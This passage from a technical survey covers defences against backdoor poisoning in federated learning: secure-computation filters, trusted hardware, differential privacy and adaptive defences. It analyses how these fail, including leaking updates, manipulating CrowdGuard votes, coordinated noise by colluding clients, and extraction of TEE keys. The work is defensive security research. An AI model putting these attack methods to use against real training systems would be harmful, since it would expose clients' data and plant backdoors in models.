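Multiplying every value by the same number $r$ hides the values' sizes but preserves their ratios. In the FLTrust version, the servers decrypt each client's update $u$ after multiplying it, parameter by parameter, by $r$ and the reference update. They know the reference update, so they can divide by it wherever it is not zero to get $r \cdot u$, which is the client's update except for its overall scale.

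That is enough for the simplest form of gradient inversion, which recovers a training example $x$ by dividing a neuron's weight gradient, $cx$, by its bias gradient, $c$. The common factor cancels:

$$\frac{r\,c\,x}{r\,c} = x$$

If clients send FedSGD gradients, the servers can therefore recover $x$ as easily as they could from an unmasked update.

The trimmed-mean version reveals $r$ times the difference between every pair of clients' updates in each parameter. A server that colludes with two clients whose updates differ can find $r$ by dividing their masked difference by the real one. It can then use $r$ and a colluding client's update to work out every other client's update from the masked differences.

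Kasyap and colleagues recognise that collusion could expose $r$ and propose adding a small random number to each masked value. But this number hides only fine detail, because it has to be less than half the smallest gap between masked values or the servers might sort them in the wrong order. Their procedures for the three filters also omit it.

The privacy proof does not resolve the problem, because it assumes that $r$ can be any number up to the point where arithmetic wraps around, so that each masked value looks random. Sorting would fail with such an $r$. For example, if arithmetic wraps at 101 and $r$ is 40, the values 1, 2 and 3 become 40, 80 and 19. Keeping the values in order requires an $r$ small enough to avoid wrapping, which the proof does not cover. The proof also treats each value separately, so it does not cover what several values masked with the same factor reveal together.

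An even more basic problem is that the commitments can reveal the updates. For each parameter $u$, a client publishes $g^u$, where $g$ is public and the same for all clients in that round. Finding $u$ would be infeasible if it could be any 256-bit number, but clients have to round their parameters to whole numbers to use them as exponents. With 20-bit precision, there are only about a million possible values, so anyone could calculate $g^u$ for all of them and look up every parameter of every update. The usual remedy is to add fresh randomness to each commitment, but the servers' checks would then have to change.

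As described, PRoVeFL therefore does not keep updates private, and the comparison that shows it running faster than ELSA is not like for like. The evidence that it stops backdoors is also weak, because Kasyap and colleagues tested a backdoor attack with up to 40% malicious clients but reported only accuracy, which a successful backdoor need not reduce.

### Rules, collusion and backdoor tests

The methods differ in which filters they can run and in how they handle a server that departs from the protocol.

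| Method | Filters it can run | If one server breaks the protocol | Evidence on backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private FLAME | FLAME | No protection | Same as for ordinary FLAME |
| ABBR | Filters that use distances between whole updates | No protection | Attack success measured, but not for adaptive backdoors |
| Qin and colleagues | FLTrust | No protection | None |
| ELSA | Norm limits | Updates stay private | Norm limits fail against adaptive backdoors |
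| FLiPD | Its own Hamming-distance filter | No protection | None, since it reports only accuracy |
| PRoVeFL | Krum, trimmed mean, FLTrust and others | An honest server can detect false results | None, since it reports only accuracy |

If both servers collude in any of these systems, they can recover every client's update by combining their shares, masks or keys. FLiPD and PRoVeFL can use more than two servers, all of which would then have to collude. Clients cannot detect collusion, because the servers can follow the protocol and pool their records afterwards. If two companies run the servers and keep their records, one could even buy the other years after training ends and read the updates.

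## Running the defence inside trusted hardware

Splitting updates between servers protects clients only if the servers don't collude, and it makes complex filters slow. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter what runs there. Running the filter in a TEE removes the need for a second server and lets the filter work on ordinary unencrypted numbers, but clients have to trust the hardware.

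### Proving which program is running

AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for servers, protects a whole virtual machine. According to *SNPGuard* (2024), the processor encrypts the virtual machine's data before writing it to memory and blocks other software from changing it. A separate security processor signs reports with a key unique to that chip. These reports let a client remotely check what a TEE is running, a process called remote attestation.

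1. The operator starts the filter program in a TEE, and the program creates a pair of encryption keys.
2. The chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the software, and signs a report containing the hash and the program's public key.
3. Each client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of a program it has approved.
4. The client encrypts its update with the public key, so only the program in the TEE can read it.
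5. The program decrypts the updates, filters them and averages the rest.
6. Only the new model leaves the TEE unencrypted.

Changing one line of the filter changes the hash, so the operator can't secretly switch the filter off. But the hash only identifies which program is running, so somebody still has to read the code to check that it filters properly and releases nothing else.

An ordinary processor can do FLAME's pairwise comparisons for 32 updates of 11 million parameters in seconds, whereas the two-server version took about four hours for a round. Running the comparisons inside a TEE slows them somewhat. Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) report in *Confidential Federated Computations* that the slowdown is greatest for programs that take in a lot of data, because the machine must copy the data into protected memory and decrypt it.

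The defence can also be as complicated as the operator likes, because clustering, trust scores and the learned policy of Li and colleagues would all run as normal code. Their version that reconstructs clients' images would too, and the images would never have to leave the TEE. However, a TEE doesn't make the filter any better at recognising attacks, so a malicious update that evades FLAME elsewhere will also evade it inside a TEE.

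### How CrowdGuard examines models

*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022; presented at a security conference in 2024) uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to let clients test one another's models without seeing them. It requires a TEE on the server and on each client, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones.

Clients and server first attest one another's TEEs. After local training, each client sends its model to the server's TEE, which forwards all the models to the clients' TEEs. Each client's TEE then runs its owner's data through every model and compares the output of every layer with the global model's output. If $d_m$ is the distance for model $m$ and $d_{\text{own}}$ is the distance for the client's own model, the score is

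$$h_m = \operatorname{sgn}(r_m - 1)\,(r_m - 1)^2, \qquad r_m = \frac{d_m}{d_{\text{own}}}$$

If the client's own model is at a distance of 2 and two others are at 3 and 6, the other two get scores of 0.25 and 4, so a twofold difference in distance becomes a sixteenfold difference in score. The TEE averages the scores for each class of image and reduces them to one number per model.

If all the models are benign, these numbers should be spread similarly above and below their median. The TEE runs statistical tests for differences in mean, variance and overall distribution, and looks for outliers. If it finds a significant difference, it splits the models into two clusters, removes the smaller one and tests the rest again. Repeating the tests helps it find several different backdoors in one round. The client then votes against the models that its TEE removed.

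These clients look for a backdoor's side effects, so they don't need images containing the trigger. BaFFLe's voters, by contrast, check only the model's final predictions.

### Combining the clients' votes

Attestation stops a malicious client from changing the test program, but the client can still feed the program false data to influence how it votes. A simple majority might not be enough protection. With 11 honest voters and nine malicious ones, a poisoned model would be admitted if just two honest voters mistakenly accepted it.

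CrowdGuard instead treats each client's votes on all the models as one ballot. The server sorts the ballots into two clusters, discards the smaller cluster and adopts the most common ballot in the other. Rieger and colleagues argue that this removes obviously false ballots first and subtler ones second.

The second step may be weaker than they suggest. One malicious client could cast such an unusual ballot that it forms the smaller cluster alone. The other eight could then cast identical ballots that are accurate except for marking one poisoned model as clean. If four of the 11 honest voters each made any mistake, only seven honest ballots would match, and the eight identical malicious ballots would win.

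If honest clients misjudged 2% of models at random, at least four would make a mistake in about half of all rounds. Two or more would misjudge a given model in only about 2% of rounds, so counting votes separately for each model would be safer in this case. The 2% error rate is hypothetical, and Rieger and colleagues report that honest clients rarely vote wrongly. An attacker might also struggle to produce exact ballots by changing data alone.

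### CrowdGuard's results

The main test used 20 clients with non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Nine were malicious and used constrain-and-scale to hide a backdoor with a natural trigger. The table gives some results for one round.

| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Median | 0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 100% | 63.8% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62.0% |

The median stopped the backdoor but left a model no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. In a separate test, the attack succeeded 80% of the time under BaFFLe and never under CrowdGuard. CrowdGuard also correctly classified every model as malicious or honest in tests with different data splits, several triggers and up to 49 malicious clients out of 100.

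The only exception was the first round of training from random weights. The paper's text says that CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the table shows that it rejected them all, honest and malicious. A lower significance threshold makes the tests flag fewer models, but the paper claims that it makes the filter more sensitive, so an operator who relied on this claim could weaken the defence.

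Rieger and colleagues conclude that adaptive attackers can't circumvent CrowdGuard, but their tests don't support so broad a conclusion. They trained malicious models to stay near the global model or to imitate an honest model's layer outputs. They did not test IBA or A3FL, whose optimised triggers may need smaller changes to the model. CrowdGuard's perfect scores also come from its designers' own tests. Several of those designers had worked on FLAME, which did much worse when others tested it.

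Checking 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds in Intel's SGX, compared with 18.1 seconds on the same processor without protection and 12.8 seconds with a graphics processor. The protection therefore adds a fairly small delay, but the traffic grows quickly. With 100 clients and 11 million parameters per model, each client would download about 4.4 GB of models per round. Using fewer voters would reduce the total work, but malicious clients could form a majority of them by chance.

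### Google's system for keyboard models

Google runs TEEs only on its servers, because few client devices have suitable ones. Eichner and colleagues published this design in 2024. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes using it to compute statistics about how people use AI tools. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses it to train models for Gboard.

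Each upload carries an access policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key management service, itself running in TEEs, gives decryption keys only to TEEs that match the policy. For training, the policy contains the complete Python program and the hashes of the software that runs it. Before uploading, a device checks the service's attestation and confirms that both the service's software and the policy appear in a public log.

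Anyone can monitor the log, read the published code and rebuild it to check that the hashes match. This is a major improvement on Google's earlier system, where device owners could not verify what the server was running. Few users will inspect the code themselves, but an outside auditor can do so without owning a participating phone.

The training system also moves the computation of updates from devices to the TEEs, so devices upload encrypted training data instead of updates. For a Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Its earlier system had used data from 8.5 million devices over 38 days. The models have had up to 10 million parameters so far, and Daly and colleagues expect that much larger ones may need TEEs with graphics processors.

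Computing updates on the server limits what a malicious client can do. The client can't multiply an update by ten or train it to resemble honest ones, because the approved program does the training. But the system does not prove that a device's data is genuine, so a client can still upload poisoned examples, and an attacker who controls many devices could use them to try to plant a backdoor.

Daly and colleagues describe no backdoor defence. The training program limits what the model reveals about each device in order to protect privacy, though this may also weaken backdoors. The threat model of Eichner and colleagues likewise focuses on people who might misuse clients' data, such as analysts and server operators.

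The system could nevertheless run an adaptive defence, since its TEEs can run any Python program. It can also save a program's encrypted state between rounds, so a defence could keep a record of each client's behaviour. If a program releases a model in round 200 and fails in round 206, it can resume from the state saved in any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. This rule is meant to protect privacy, but would also stop an operator from erasing many rounds of trust scores.

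The published code would have to set the defence's thresholds. Programs can load settings that the operator supplies during training, and these need not be public. If the clipping bound were one of them, the operator could make it too large to have any effect. The published code would therefore need to limit any setting that could weaken the defence.

### Trust in the chip, the code and the building

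Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the service provider are independent and don't collude. The system in *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack*, which runs on Intel's SGX, also relies on the manufacturer to implement the protection correctly.

The approved code must also be free of errors that leak data or disable the filter. Attestation cannot detect such errors, because a faulty program has a valid hash too. Eichner and colleagues suggest that devices could require approval from an independent auditor as well as the provider, but the production system they described did not require this.

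A TEE may also leak information through side channels, such as how long a program runs or which parts of memory it uses. Filters are particularly vulnerable because their steps often depend on the updates. If a clustering program processes accepted updates and skips rejected ones, its memory accesses could reveal which clients it rejected. Programs can hide these patterns by randomising their memory accesses, but this adds significant overhead. Filtering in a TEE therefore has low overhead partly because it leaves some side channels open.

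Eichner and colleagues excluded side channels and physical attacks from their guarantee. They excluded physical attacks partly because these required great sophistication, but that reason soon became much weaker.

### Attacks on server TEEs in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, researchers published two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which place a device between a server's memory and its circuit board. Both exploit how current server TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore learn something from repeated ciphertexts without breaking the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that a proper fix requires changes to the processor's encryption hardware.

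The TEE.fail device cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers used it to extract cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including, in some cases, attestation keys from fully updated machines. They also used extracted keys to make Nvidia's graphics processors appear protected when they were not.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors without physical access. The chip uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so an attacker who obtained the secret could sign false reports.

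Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail, as SecurityWeek reported, but SC Media reported that neither planned to issue mitigations. AMD has introduced mitigations for some other attacks on memory, but operators who use current hardware still have to rely on physical security against attacks like TEE.fail.

*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. The guards keep outsiders away from the machines, but they work for the data centre's operator, so physical security offers little reassurance to clients who don't trust the operator.

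CrowdGuard is more vulnerable because it sends every client's model to machines that other clients own. A malicious client has unlimited physical access to its own machine, and if it broke that machine's TEE, it could expose everyone's updates. Rieger and colleagues assume all the TEEs are secure.

### What an attacker gains when a TEE fails

A leak can also destroy the guarantee that the right program ran. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attacker who extracts the key for an attested connection can send any update and still appear to be running the approved program. An attacker with an attestation key can present an ordinary program as a protected one. Clients would then encrypt their updates to a program that could read them and falsely report that it had filtered them.

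| Where the TEE is used | What an attacker could read | What an attacker could forge |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on the server | Every client's update | The filter's decisions |
| CrowdGuard | Every client's update, through the server or one client's machine | Clients' votes or the server's decisions |
| Google's training system | Clients' training data | Proof that an approved program is processing the data |

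A TEE breach would expose the most in Google's system because its TEEs hold the training data itself, so an attacker would not need gradient inversion. The key service deletes old decryption keys to limit how long uploads stay readable, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on time. Deletion also cannot protect data that an attacker has already decrypted.

Guo and colleagues try to keep the filter's decisions trustworthy even if an attacker can read the TEE's memory. For each step, the hardware signs a record linking the input, program and output. An auditor can follow these records from the clients' data to the final model. The signing key never enters memory that software can read, so reading that memory does not let an attacker forge records. Their prototype reduced training speed by less than 12%, but the full design needs changes to the chip's firmware.

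This approach protects the verdict but does not keep updates private, and it still depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. The attack on EPYC Milan extracted this kind of secret. Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with secure multi-party computation in future. If each of two non-colluding servers held its share of every update in a TEE, breaking one TEE would not reveal any updates, but the servers would again have to do the slower calculations on shares.

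## Differential privacy as a limit on attackers

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one client can change the trained model. It is meant to protect clients, since a model that hardly depends on one client's data can't reveal much about that client. The limit also applies to malicious clients, and it works without anyone deciding which updates look suspicious. How well it protects against attackers depends on who enforces the limit and how many attackers there are.

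### Clipping and noise

User-level DP compares training with and without one particular client. Training is partly random, so each version has some probability of producing any given outcome. A training method $M$ satisfies user-level $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in E] + \delta$$

for every set of outcomes $E$, whenever $D$ and $D'$ differ by all the data of one client. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, adding one client can raise a probability of 10% to at most 16.5%.

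To achieve this, the server clips every update to length $S$, adds up the clipped updates, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before dividing by the number of clients $m$:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{Clip}(\Delta_i^t, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2S^2 I)\right)$$

Clipping is necessary because the noise has to hide the largest contribution any client could make. If the clipping bound $S$ is 2, no client can move the sum by more than 2. With a noise multiplier $\sigma$ of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, so an observer cannot confidently tell whether a particular client took part.

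Every round uses up some of the privacy budget, and the final $\varepsilon$ covers all of training. Simply adding the $\varepsilon$ values of 100 rounds at 0.1 each gives 10. Formulas called privacy accountants usually give a much lower total, partly because each client takes part in only some of the rounds.

Many federated systems provide only record-level DP, which protects a single training example. This is a much weaker limit on attackers, because a malicious client controls all of its own examples.

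### Who adds the noise

In central DP, the server clips the updates and adds the noise. Clients have to trust it to do both and to keep their updates private.

In distributed DP, the clients add the noise themselves and use secure aggregation, so the server sees only the noisy sum. Each of $n$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma S/\sqrt{n}$, which gives the total noise a standard deviation of $\sigma S$, the same as if the server had added it. If 20 of 100 clients leave out their noise, the standard deviation falls to 89% of the intended level, which honest clients can offset by adding slightly more.

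In local DP, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, so clients need not trust the server. But the noise accumulates. If each of 100 clients adds as much noise as a trusted server would add to the sum, the total noise is ten times as large.

| Form of DP | What the server sees | Noise in the sum of 100 updates | What limits a malicious client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every update | $\sigma S$ | The server's clipping |
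| Distributed | Only the noisy sum | $\sigma S$ | Nothing, unless clients prove that they clipped |
| Local | Noisy individual updates | $10\sigma S$ | Only checks that the server can make on noisy updates |

Distributed DP can therefore protect honest clients' privacy without limiting attackers. A malicious client that skips the clipping can send an update of length 100 instead of 2, and secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing it. Efficiently proving that a client has clipped its update was still an open research problem according to *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

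### The bound on several attackers

Suppose that training without any attackers has probability $p_0$ of producing the model they want. Adding one attacker multiplies that probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$ when $\delta = 0$. Adding a second multiplies it by at most $e^\varepsilon$ again, so with $k$ attackers

$$p_k \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_0$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.02$, the bound grows as follows.

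| Malicious clients | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.054 |
| 4 | 0.148 |
| 7 | 0.662 |
| 8 | No limit, since the formula gives 1.09 |

The bound covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, because it doesn't depend on what the attackers send. If $\delta$ is not zero, the right-hand side has an extra term:

$$\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

For four attackers at $\varepsilon=0.5$, this is about $9.8\,\delta$. A $\delta$ of 0.00001 adds almost nothing to the bound, but a $\delta$ of 0.0029 raises it from 0.148 to 0.176.

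$k$ counts all the malicious clients that may take part in training, not just those in one round. If 1% of 10 million phones are malicious, $k$ is 100,000, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00001 to stop them from tripling a probability. The bound compares training with the attackers to training without them. Turning an honest client malicious counts as two changes, because it removes one client and adds another, so four such attackers at $\varepsilon=0.5$ exceed the limit in the example.

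The bound is also weak when a trigger often fools a clean model. In tests by Dao and colleagues, some optimised triggers did so up to 60% of the time, and at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the bound would allow a single attacker to raise that to 99%. Differential privacy limits the influence of honest clients as much as that of attackers, so a model with a strong guarantee can learn little from the one hospital that treats a rare disease.

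Deployed systems tend to have privacy budgets too large for this bound to be useful. The differentially private Spanish-language model that Google announced for Gboard in 2022 had a guarantee corresponding to an $\varepsilon$ of about 9 at a very small $\delta$. At that level, one attacker could multiply a probability by about 8,000. Even at $\varepsilon = 3$, a common choice in experiments, one attacker could raise a probability of 0.02 to 0.40, and with two attackers the bound exceeds 1.

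### Certified predictions

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use the bound to certify individual predictions. They train many models with fresh randomness and average their confidence in each class. Let $F_A$ be the average confidence in the top class and $F_B$ the average in the runner-up. When $\delta=0$, $k$ attackers can at worst divide $F_A$ by $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and multiply $F_B$ by the same factor. The prediction therefore stays the same if

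$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A}{F_B}$$

If the averages are 0.9 and 0.1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the limit is 2.2, so the prediction is safe against two attackers. Lowering $\varepsilon$ raises the limit directly but also requires more noise, which makes the models less confident and brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. A moderate $\varepsilon$ therefore gives the best result.

Xie and colleagues tested this with 200 clients and a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. The best setting was $\varepsilon = 0.63$, where accuracy was 97% and some predictions were safe against about four attackers, or 2% of clients. For a model that distinguishes aeroplanes from birds, certificates covered the most attackers when $\varepsilon$ was about 0.15. Certificates covered fewer attackers when the data were non-IID.

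The choice of $\delta$ also restricts the digit result. With $\delta$ included, the limit is

$$k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{F_A(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^\varepsilon-1)+\delta}$$

At their $\delta$ of 0.0029, this gives only 4.5 even for a model that is completely certain of its answer.

These certificates provide less evidence of protection against backdoors than they appear to. Xie and colleagues calculated them on ordinary test images, whose labels a backdoor attacker doesn't want to change. The theorem would also cover images with the trigger, but they did not report certified accuracy for those. They also averaged 1,000 models per certificate. As they acknowledge, each model uses the privacy budget again, so the total $\varepsilon$ would be about 630 by simple addition. Using one model preserves privacy but gives a poor estimate of the averages the certificate depends on.

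A second certificate sets a lower bound on the attacker's loss, which is the model's average error measured against the attacker's labels. With $\delta=0$, $k$ attackers cannot reduce this loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. Stronger privacy always raises the bound, but it can still be too low to help. For example, if a model gives the attacker's label 5% confidence on a triggered image, the loss is about 3. Under this bound, four attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ could cut the loss to 0.41, which corresponds to 67% confidence.

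### What the first experiments found

Early experiments tested whether clipping and noise work better in practice than worst-case analysis implies. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reported that a backdoor remained effective under participant-level DP if attackers made up at least 5% of the clients in a round. Tighter clipping and more noise stopped the backdoor but greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

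Sun and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained a digit classifier on data from 3,383 writers, 30 of whom took part in each round. One attacker in every round tried to make the model read certain writers' sevens as ones. Clipping updates to length 3 largely stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, since about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. Clipping at 5 failed by itself but worked better with a little noise. They called this "weak" DP because the noise, like FLAME's, was too small to provide meaningful privacy.

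Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro repeated the test with real privacy budgets in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020). They used 2,400 clients, 24 of them per round, and one attacker in every round. The attacker changed a single pixel to make the model read any digit as zero.

| Defence | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
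| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping at 5 | 37% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 5 with weak noise | 16% | About 90% |
| Clipping at 3 | 7% | About 90% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon=8$ | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 6% | 78% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon=7.5$ | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, $\varepsilon=3$ | 10% | 62% or 69% |

The paper gives both figures for accuracy in the last row. Its local DP is also record-level, so the local and central values of $\varepsilon$ do not measure the same protection.

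In Naseri and colleagues' test, clipping with a bound of 3 stopped the attack almost as well as central DP at $\varepsilon=3$ and kept accuracy about 12 percentage points higher. Their conclusion that DP defends better than clipping alone depends on comparing DP with clipping at a bound of 5. The noise was necessary for privacy, but this test gives little reason to add it as a defence against backdoors.

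The good result for central DP was also observed against only one attack, and its $\varepsilon$ does not guarantee it. Privacy accounting usually relies on the server choosing clients at random, so that each client misses most rounds. Here the attacker joined every round, so it had more influence than the stated $\varepsilon$ allows for.

DP was less effective in two harder cases. On Reddit comments from 51,548 users, central DP at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ reduced attack success from about 80% to between 39% and 50%, and next-word accuracy from about 20% to 16%. On the digit task with 10 attackers among 100 clients, central DP at $\varepsilon = 3$ left attack success at 20% and reduced accuracy from 98% to 82%.

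### Attackers who leave out their noise

Local DP relies on each client to add noise on its own device. For their record-level guarantee, Xie and colleagues assume that attackers also add this noise, since federated clients often run a fixed program. But an attacker who fully controls a device can change the program. Naseri and colleagues found that when only the honest clients used local DP, a backdoor became stronger than under plain averaging, because clipping and noise weakened the honest updates but not the malicious ones.

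An attacker who leaves out the noise can be easier to detect. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, honest updates have length 1 before noise is added, and each client adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every parameter. The noise has length about 10, so an update of length 1 without noise is easy to spot.

An attacker who adds the noise is much harder to detect. Two identical honest updates have a cosine similarity of 1 before noise and about 0.01 afterwards, which is about the size of the random variation. A malicious update at right angles to the honest ones has an expected similarity of 0, so a filter that compares one pair can barely distinguish it from an honest update. The noise still weakens the backdoor, but the filter adds little protection.

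Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, studied backdoor attacks under record-level local DP against six filters, including FLAME, Multi-Krum and FreqFed. Attackers who skipped the DP noise had a strong effect but were easier to detect, while those who added it usually escaped detection but had a weaker backdoor.

Colluding attackers can avoid this trade-off by coordinating their noise. Each malicious update then looks like an honest noisy one, but the false noise cancels when the server adds the updates, much as masks cancel in secure aggregation. Li and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 90.3% across four datasets, 1.74 times that of the simpler attacks. The attackers did not need to know which filter the server used. Every countermeasure Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy, and none worked in every setting.

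This is consistent with the bound on $k$ attackers, which requires user-level DP and a party that limits every client's whole contribution. Here, the clients themselves did the clipping and added the noise, at the level of individual training examples. A server that also clipped whole updates would shrink the hidden backdoor along with the false noise, but it would also shrink honest clients' noisy updates.

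### Why stronger local privacy can help attackers

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attacks meant to ruin the model's accuracy. They used 20 clients, two of them malicious, and compared attackers who added the noise local DP requires with attackers who omitted it. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with local DP and plain averaging, the error rate was 36.8% without an attack, 60.6% when the attackers added noise, and 90.0% when they didn't, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

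A more capable attacker, who knew how many clients were honest and estimated their updates, reached 90.0% either way. Defenders therefore can't rely on local noise to weaken an attack, even when the attackers add it.

Filters changed whether attackers did better by adding their noise or omitting it. On clothing images with three malicious clients, Multi-Krum kept the error rate at 22.5% when attackers omitted the noise, almost the same as with no attack, but the error rate was 30.6% when they added it. This agrees with the detection results of Li and colleagues. But with trimmed mean and PrivateFL, a protocol in which each client also keeps a private input layer, the error rate was 55.5% when attackers omitted the noise and 30.4% when they added it.

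One of the tested protocols, LDP-FL, makes it easy to see why strong privacy can give attackers more influence. Each client replaces every parameter with one of two values:

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^\varepsilon+1}{e^\varepsilon-1}$$

Here $c$ is the centre of the permitted range and $r$ is half its width. An honest client picks between the two values at random, with probabilities that make the average equal its true parameter, but a malicious client can always pick the value it prefers.

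If true parameters lie between −1 and 1, the two values are about ±2.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ and ±20 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. One malicious client among 20 can therefore shift the average by 0.11 at $\varepsilon=1$ and by 1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The server cannot reject the value 20, because honest clients send it about half the time.

Wang and colleagues also found that lower privacy budgets made the models more vulnerable. At $\varepsilon=0.75$, attackers who controlled 5% to 10% of clients could mount highly effective attacks on the two noise-based protocols, even with a robust aggregation rule. Their main tests used much weaker privacy, with $\varepsilon=13$ for MNIST and 85 for CIFAR-10. None of these tests involved backdoors.

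### Adapting the clipping bound and the noise

Under DP, a clipping bound that is too high also forces the server to add more noise. One remedy is to clip at the median update length each round, as FLAME does, but the median depends on clients' private updates. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that publishing it leaks a little information, which slightly weakens both the privacy guarantee and any robustness certificate based on that guarantee. Median clipping certified robustness against the most attackers on images of aeroplanes and birds and on tweets, while a fixed bound did best on digits.

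The server can adapt the bound privately by asking each client for one bit, which is 1 if its update is shorter than the current bound. The server adds noise to the total and adjusts the bound $C$:

$$C \leftarrow C\,e^{-\eta(b-0.5)}$$

Here $b$ is the noisy share of clients that answered 1, and $\eta$ is a step size. If 70% of updates are shorter than the bound and $\eta=0.2$, the bound falls by about 4%. Over several rounds, it approaches the median update length.

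These bits use little of the privacy budget. Suppose the updates alone would need noise with $\sigma=1$. If the server also publishes the count of bits with a noise standard deviation of 10, it can keep the same overall guarantee by raising $\sigma$ to 1.005. The count can also go through secure aggregation if the protocol restricts each entry to 0 or 1. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and always answer 0, the bound settles at the 62.5th percentile of honest update lengths instead of the median.

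The server can adapt without using extra privacy budget by following a schedule fixed before training, responding to public data, or examining noisy models it has already released. But a filter that reads clients' updates can use far more budget than the standard calculation assumes. If one client's presence changes the clusters and causes the filter to reject ten others, the sum can change by $11S$ instead of $S$, so noise designed to hide a change of $S$ would be too small.

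Adaptive noise can also spread the privacy budget unevenly over training. In a simple case where every client takes part in every round, the privacy loss per round is proportional to $1/\sigma_t^2$. A hundred rounds at $\sigma_t=10$ therefore use the same total budget as 50 rounds at 20 followed by 50 at about 7.6. The second schedule adds less noise in late rounds, when honest updates are usually shorter and noise does more damage. The bound on attackers stays the same because it depends on the total budget, but lower noise near the end could make it easier to plant a backdoor that survives into the finished model.

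In *Secure and Efficient Federated Learning with Adaptive Differential Privacy*, Seyedi, Rahmati and Seyedi (2026) present HEAD-FL, a system that combines homomorphic encryption with noise that changes each round. They track the total privacy loss with Rényi DP, a form of DP whose losses are easy to add across rounds, and then convert it to $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. They report a better balance between privacy and accuracy than fixed noise provides. That comparison is fair only if the total includes the privacy loss from any private information used to set the noise.

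HEAD-FL addresses servers that try to infer private data or return a false sum, and it tolerates clients that drop out. It verifies the aggregation but not the updates.

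## Running an adaptive defence on hidden updates

An adaptive defence measures the clients' updates, chooses a response, applies it and releases a new model. When the updates are hidden, each step has to work without anyone reading them, and its result can still reveal something about them. The clients also need a reason to believe that the server ran the defence.

### One round, step by step

Suppose a server runs FedStrategist without reading any update. FedStrategist picks averaging, the median or Krum each round. A round could go like this.

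| Step | Computation | Who learns the result | What someone has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Each client trains, then publishes a value that fixes its update without showing it | Nobody learns the update | Every later step uses the same update |
| Observe | Secure sums give the three signals | The server | Each client's entries match its update |
| Choose | The policy turns the signals into a rule | The server and the clients | The server followed the policy |
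| Apply | The rule combines the hidden updates | Ideally, nobody sees more than the combined update | The rule ran correctly on every committed update |
| Release | The server publishes the model and measures its accuracy on clean reference data | Everyone gets the model, but only the server sees the accuracy | The model contains the rule's output |

The server has to announce which rule it chose so that clients can take part in the right protocol. Clients therefore have to commit to their updates before the announcement. Otherwise, a malicious client could send a harmless update when the server picked Krum and a scaled one when it picked averaging.

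Clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a hidden value has a stated property without revealing anything else about it. The server's choice is harder to check. Anyone who has the signals and the policy's weights can repeat the calculation, but the weights depend on past rewards, and the rewards depend on accuracy measured on data that only the server holds. A dishonest server could therefore train the policy to select averaging by reporting false accuracies.

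### FedStrategist's signals from secure sums

Haque and colleagues calculate their three signals from updates that the server can read. The derivation below is new to this report and shows that secure sums are enough to calculate the same signals.

Each of $N$ clients submits four entries: its update $\Delta_i$, the update's length $n_i$, the square of that length, and the update scaled to length 1, $u_i = \Delta_i/n_i$. The server learns only the four totals. The length of the average update is $\lVert\sum_i\Delta_i\rVert/N$, and the variance of the lengths is

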